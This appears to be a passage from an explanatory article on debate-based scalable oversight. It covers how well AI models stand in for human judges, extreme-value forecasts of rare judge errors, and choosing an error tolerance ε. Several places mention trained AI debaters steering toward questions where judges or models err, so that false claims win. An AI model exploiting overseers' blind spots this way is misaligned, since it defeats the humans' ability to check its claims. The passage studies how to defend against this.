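Current AI models are poor substitutes for human debate judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, GPT-4o judged 69.8% of COVID-19 debates correctly, close to the 70.1% for people, but it agreed with them on only 67.9% of judgments. These figures imply that GPT-4o was wrong in about 47% of the cases that people got wrong and 23% of the cases they got right. Giving the model a human judge's background and beliefs raised its accuracy to as much as 78.5%, but its agreement with people was still only 66.1%. Using this version in place of people would have overstated their accuracy.

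AI judges can also react differently to debate. Carro and colleagues found that debate made people more accurate, but the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that was not quite statistically significant. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Two experimenters who each used one of these models as a stand-in for human judges could have reached opposite conclusions.

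The correction also assumes that the AI model performs equally well in both samples. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that uneven performance can bias the results and proposes separate corrections for different kinds of output. Trained debaters could make performance uneven by moving to questions where the model predicts human errors badly.

More simulated answers do not solve these problems. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) measures how closely a model imitates people by the number of real respondents it can replace. If a simulated judge could replace 50 people, the experimenter would still learn only about as much from a million of its answers as from 50 people.

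### Extrapolating from common errors to rare ones

Engineers often predict extreme events, such as the highest flood in a century, from the pattern of less extreme ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applies this approach to AI systems. A small test may find no harmful answers even though the model would give some after release, when it receives far more queries. The paper therefore measures the probability that each query produces a harmful answer, which can be above zero even if the model's first answer to that query is harmless.

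The highest of these probabilities rises as the number of queries grows. Let Q(n) be the level that one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for large n

−ln(−ln Q(n))

increases in a straight line with ln n. Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extended it to larger numbers.

For judges, Q(n) would be the share of people who get a question wrong. Suppose one question in 100 misleads at least 2% of judges and one in 1,000 misleads at least 8%. The line then predicts the following:

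| Rarity of the question | Share of judges who get it wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2% (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20% (predicted) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 35% (predicted) |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 51% (predicted) |

About one question in a million would therefore mislead most judges. This share matters when large panels vote, and certifying it directly would take about three million test questions.

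Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the risk of the riskiest query among as many as 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to predict the risk among 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

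They also forecast the share of queries whose probability of producing a harmful answer exceeds a given level, which most closely matches the share of questions that mislead most judges. A typical forecast was off by a factor of six or seven, while the simpler method was off by a factor of thousands. The results therefore depend heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. Even a sevenfold error is too large for certification unless the forecast is far below the threshold. If the predicted rate is 0.05%, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.007% to 0.35%.

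Data from human judges would also be expensive. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could calculate a probability directly from the model. When they had to sample answers, they collected 100 to 500 per query. Asking 100 people each of 1,000 questions would take 100,000 judgments, although the experimenter could avoid many of these by dropping questions that the first few judges find easy.

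The forecast works only if the questions that mislead everyone are extreme cases of the questions that mislead a few people. This is plausible for long sentences or complicated arithmetic, where mistakes become more common as difficulty increases, but less plausible for a false belief that a whole profession shares. In the blind-spot pool, a sample that missed the few questions on which all judges err would contain no errors, leaving nothing to extrapolate from.

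The test questions must also come from the same distribution as those in use. Jones and colleagues assumed this and did not test what happens when the assumption fails. They note that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model, as trained debaters would adapt their arguments to the judge.

### Setting ε by what keeps the system useful

Replying to Wei Dai in the comments on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving suggests, as a second option, raising ε until the protocol stops making progress on a task such as AI safety research, then lowering it a little. Irving expects to use the same approach for other safety settings that make a system less capable.

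Suppose developers run the protocol on 200 claims they know to be true. When Bob may overwrite the answers to 0.1% of questions, honest debaters win 97% of these debates. They win 94% at 0.5% and 88% at 1%, but only 45% at 2%. The developers choose 1%. Finding this limit takes a few hundred debates, because the outcome they measure is common.

This approach protects against human error as much as the system can while remaining useful. A stricter setting would reject so many true claims that developers might switch to a method with no such protection. A high tolerance also makes the judges easier to certify.

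But the choice of ε is not evidence of how often judges are wrong. The developers would choose 1% whether judges err on 0.3% of questions, which is within the limit for the protocol in the example, or on 3%, which exceeds it. This is because honest debaters' success on known true claims does not show how many false claims would also win.

The ε setting may also become less protective as the work gets harder. A claim that follows from any of 60 contract clauses can survive many overwritten answers, but a new research result may depend on one long chain of reasoning. If the protocol stops being useful for such research when ε is above 0.1%, developers would have to set ε no higher than that, even though judges probably make more mistakes on research than on contracts.

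Usefulness can be hard to measure too. On open research questions, people may count a convincing false result as progress, especially if it exploits a mistake that they share with the judges. Developers can reduce this risk by setting ε on problems with known answers, but that setting may not suit new problems.

To use the chosen ε as evidence of safety, developers would still have to show that judges' error rate stays within ε on the questions that trained debaters bring them. In the example, that requires at least 299 judgments with reliable reference answers, and more if the same people make many of the judgments.
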